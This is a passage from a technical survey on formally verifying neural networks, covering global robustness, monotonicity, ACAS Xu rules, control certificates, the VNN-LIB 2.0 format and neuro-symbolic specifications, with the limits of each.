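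The weakness of both versions is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. If x runs from −10 to 10 and we divide both scores by 10, every label stays the same but confidence never exceeds 73%. Both versions then hold at τ = 75% for every ε, because no input is confident enough for them to apply. A proof is therefore informative only if we also know what share of held-out inputs have confidence above τ. A proof also doesn't show that the confident answers are right, since it would still hold if the two labels were swapped everywhere.

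*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes the threshold instead of choosing it. It measures confidence by the margin, the highest score minus the second highest. Its tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest margin above which a given change to the input can never change the label. In the one-input example with ε = 1.5, this bound is 1.5. Rescaling the scores multiplies the bound and every input's margin by the same factor, so the same inputs stay above the bound.

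VHAGaR also handles changes such as adjusting the image's brightness, rotating it or blocking out part of it. In one experiment on an MNIST network, it found the exact margin above which blackening a 3 by 3 square in the centre can never change the network's answer from "2" to "3". Across all the experiments, with a three-hour time limit, the average gap between its upper and lower limits on the bound was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

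The bound covers every possible image, including noise, which may make it much stricter than real images require. VHAGaR's lower limit was on average 9.2 times the limit found by testing images from a dataset. Some of that difference could come from attacks that the dataset test missed, but some is probably due to images that no camera would produce. If the bound is higher than the margins of most real digits, the guarantee covers few of them.

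Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an "uncertain" answer to the classifier. Let K be a limit on how fast the difference between any two scores can change as the input moves. The classifier answers "uncertain" whenever the margin between its top two scores is below Kε. Otherwise, no input change of size ε or less can let another label overtake the winner, so two inputs within ε of each other never get different definite labels.

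Proving this guarantee requires a valid value for K but no search over pairs of inputs. If the value is larger than necessary, the guarantee still holds, but the classifier answers "uncertain" on more inputs. In the one-input example, K is 1, so with ε = 1.5 the classifier is uncertain between −1.5 and 1.5. If the best available estimate of K were 2, that interval would double to between −3 and 3. A classifier that always answers "uncertain" also satisfies the guarantee, so the share of real inputs with a correct definite answer matters as much as the guarantee.

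### Comparing two copies of a network

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of inputs and neurons. An undecided neuron has up to four combinations of states across the two copies, and far more neurons are undecided because each copy's input can be anywhere in the domain.

Bollig's network shows why the verifier must analyse the copies jointly. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic on one copy gives an output between 0 and 2, so separate analyses allow the two outputs to differ by 2. Tracking the differences between the copies gives a tighter bound. Between copies, x₁ − x₂ can differ by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so neuron a also differs by at most 0.2. Neuron b differs by at most 0.1, and c is always zero, so the outputs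 differ by at most 0.3. Splitting the problem by whether a is on or off in each copy gives the true limit of 0.1.

A program that splits the input domain and checks each piece separately can miss pairs of nearby inputs on opposite sides of a cut. If it cuts an input's range at 0.5, for example, it never compares 0.49 with 0.51. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues avoid this in their tool, TwoSafe, by making the pieces overlap slightly.

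The networks in the 2024 study had at most 50 neurons. The study's method also approximated softmax with straight lines, and the error of this approximation grows with the number of labels. By the study's formula, the main part of the error is zero for two labels but can reach one third for five and one half for ten. If confidence is above τ, the highest score must exceed every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9, so TwoSafe replaces the confidence condition with this condition on the margin. The table shows the lowest threshold, among those tried from 0.6 up, that TwoSafe could prove at ε = 0.001 within two hours.

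| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | One input above τ (2024 version) | Both inputs above τ (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6, in 1.3 s | 0.6, in 2.0 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9, in 0.7 s | 0.8, in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.7, in 6,742 s | 0.6, in 6,914 s |
| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6, in 1.4 s | 0.6, in 11 s |

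The activity network is the largest but took only seconds, perhaps because its training penalised large weights. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that this network labels differently, each with more than 60% confidence. For ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only a small part of the domain, where three of the five inputs vary by at most 0.08 out of a full range of about 1. The radius of 0.001 is also small. For inputs that run from −1 to 1, it is 0.05% of the range, or about an eighth of one brightness step in an image.

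Fukuda and colleagues handle larger networks with numerical outputs. Their tool, SABRE, first bounds the differences between the copies, as in the calculation above. If these bounds are not enough, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into cases according to which copy gives that neuron the larger input.

| Network | Neurons | Time limit (seconds) | Problems | Solved without splitting | Solved by splitting |
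|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 420 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 600 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 600 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 1,800 to 7,200 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 6,287 | 1,800 to 7,200 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. The ACAS Xu problems that needed splitting took 86 seconds on average. Splitting on differences solved 67 of these, while the two methods that split on individual neurons solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR-10, however, those two methods solved more problems than SABRE, 28 and 31 compared with 23.

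For every image network, Ω is a box around one seed image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. Within that box, SABRE compares pairs of images that differ by at most 1/256 to 3/256. The image results are not global in the ordinary sense, because the specification still needs a reference input and so still has the coverage problem. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen noted in 2025 that global verifiers could not handle networks as large as local ones could, which is why designers still estimate global robustness from balls around test images.

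### Rules from the task

An engineer who knows what the inputs mean can often write a rule that needs only one copy of the network. ACAS Xu has nine original properties of this kind. Katz and colleagues published their numbers in 2017 with the verifier Reluplex. The rule about an intruder straight ahead applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
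- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead.
- Its heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians (178°), so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft.
- The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

The network's preferred advice must then not be "clear of conflict".

A verifier handles this like any other box with a linear output condition. But the sides of the box have physical meanings, and the required output comes from aviation knowledge rather than from the label of a reference input. The proof covers every encounter in the box, including those unlike any on record. Activation patterns and balls around sample points covered only part of the ACAS Xu region examined earlier.

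The translation into numbers can still go wrong. ACAS Xu measures angles from −π to π, so an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 radians is also flying almost directly towards the aircraft, but the condition "at least 3.10" excludes it. Someone who read only the verbal rule would think the proof covered both cases. The rule also forbids only one piece of advice, so a network could satisfy it and still recommend turning the wrong way.

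Kessler and colleagues wrote rules for their gliding drone over the full range of its training data. The drone should follow a descending line, and one rule requires the controller to pitch it down whenever it is more than a distance y* above the line:

If x₆ ≥ −x₅ + y*, then f(x) ≥ 0.187,

where x₅ and x₆ are the horizontal and vertical positions and f(x) sets the drone's centre of mass. The condition links two inputs, so the region is a box with a slanted cut through it, which not every verifier accepts.

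The proof succeeded for the original controller only once y* reached 46, although the horizontal position in the training data never exceeds 41.7. Robust training reduced this threshold to 30, and training on the rule reduced it to 27 at best. Kessler and colleagues call margins this wide useless in practice. The controller has only 11 hidden neurons, so network size is unlikely to be the obstacle. One possible obstacle is the domain, which allows any combination of speed, angle and position within the recorded ranges, including combinations that never occur in flight. A controller may fail the rule only on those combinations and still fly well, just as a classifier may fail only on noise.

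Monotonicity is another property that comes from knowledge of the task. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if everything else stays the same. For feature i, the specification is:

For all x and x′ in Ω with x_i ≤ x′_i and all other features equal:  f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A monotonicity specification has no radius, label or reference input. Verifying it generally means comparing two copies of the network, but sometimes the slopes are enough. In Bollig's network with inputs between 0 and 1, raising x₂ by a small amount raises b by the same amount and lowers a by at most that much, so the output never falls. Like global robustness, monotonicity restricts how the output may change, so a constant network satisfies it.

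Control certificates provide a stronger guarantee, about everything that happens after the system starts. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state of the system, and it is often a neural network itself. To prove safety, a verifier checks two conditions over the whole state space:

1. Every state with V ≤ 0 is safe.
2. From every state with V ≤ 0, the controller's next action leads to another state with V ≤ 0.

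If both conditions hold, a system that starts with V ≤ 0 stays safe forever, because the second condition applies again at each step. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 2 metres of a line, and the controller halves its signed distance s from the line at each step. With V = |s| − 1, both conditions hold. They still hold if wind pushes the vehicle by up to 0.5 metres per step, because the controller brings a vehicle that is 1 metre away to 0.5 metres, and the wind can push it back to 1 metre at most. A stronger wind breaks the second condition. The cersyve benchmark in the verification contest consists of certificates of this kind for small control systems.

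This approach requires a mathematical model of how the system moves. If the equations are wrong, the proof does not apply to the real vehicle. But an engineer can test the equations by experiment and add a disturbance like the wind to allow for their errors.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The original VNN-LIB format allowed only one network per file, which made many of these properties hard to express. To compare two copies of a network, researchers first had to merge them into one larger network, as Kessler and colleagues did to test their drone controller's robustness. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the network that will be deployed, and that the verifier cannot detect that the file's two halves are identical.

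In version 2.0, a query can declare a second network equal to the first and give each its own input variables. For global robustness, the query constrains the two inputs to differ by at most ε in every feature and their outputs to differ by more than δ. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Because the networks are declared equal, the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy on the other. A query can also declare a second network with the same structure but different weights, to check that retraining or compression has not changed the outputs much.

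The new version also lets a query refer to neurons inside the network, so users can specify an activation pattern directly. Each variable has a numerical type. A user who chooses "real" lets the verifier ignore computer rounding errors and accepts that the proof may then be wrong for the deployed network. The language has addition and multiplication but no exponential function, so users must either express a confidence threshold as a condition on the margin, as in TwoSafe, or include a softmax layer in the network file.

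According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest came with a version 2.0 file. Tools could read most of these files and used version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they could not read. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027. Version 2.0 makes it easier to write properties that compare copies of a network, but someone still has to decide which property the network should have.

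### Rules about what an image shows

Rules in physical units work for inputs with few dimensions and clear meanings, such as distances, speeds and incomes. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that such rules usually consist of ranges for the inputs and outputs. Nobody can write such ranges for "a stop sign ahead", because the sign can appear anywhere in the image, at many sizes and in many kinds of light, so one pixel's value is almost no help in telling whether the sign is there.

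Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network supply the missing definition. If g is a network that recognises stop signs and f is the driving network, the specification becomes:

For every image x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake".

A verifier can check this by feeding the same image to both networks. The specification has no reference image or radius, and an engineer can read it and agree with it.

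The verifier, however, proves a rule about g's answers, not about stop signs. If g misses 5% of real stop signs, the proof does not cover those images. The network g probably also has adversarial examples, such as patterns of noise that it labels "stop sign". To satisfy the specification, the driving network must brake for these too, so a sensible network can fail. As with generators, people can judge a counterexample but have nothing to inspect after a successful proof, which is possible even if both networks overlook the same faded signs.

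*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, by Mangal and colleagues, uses CLIP instead of training a separate recogniser for each concept. A rule could require that any image classified as "truck" match "wheels" more closely than "ears". The method fits a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of images to CLIP's, and checks the rule on those representations instead of on pixels. This makes verification much easier, but the proof then depends on both the map and CLIP. The verifier may also consider representations that no image produces.

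The taxiing study used its second network in the opposite direction, to generate images from known positions. Both generators and recognisers can exclude real images, but a recogniser can also accept meaningless ones. One can measure how often a recogniser makes each error on labelled photographs, but the results apply only to photographs like those in the test set. A verifier searches every possible image, so these measurements don't limit what it will find.
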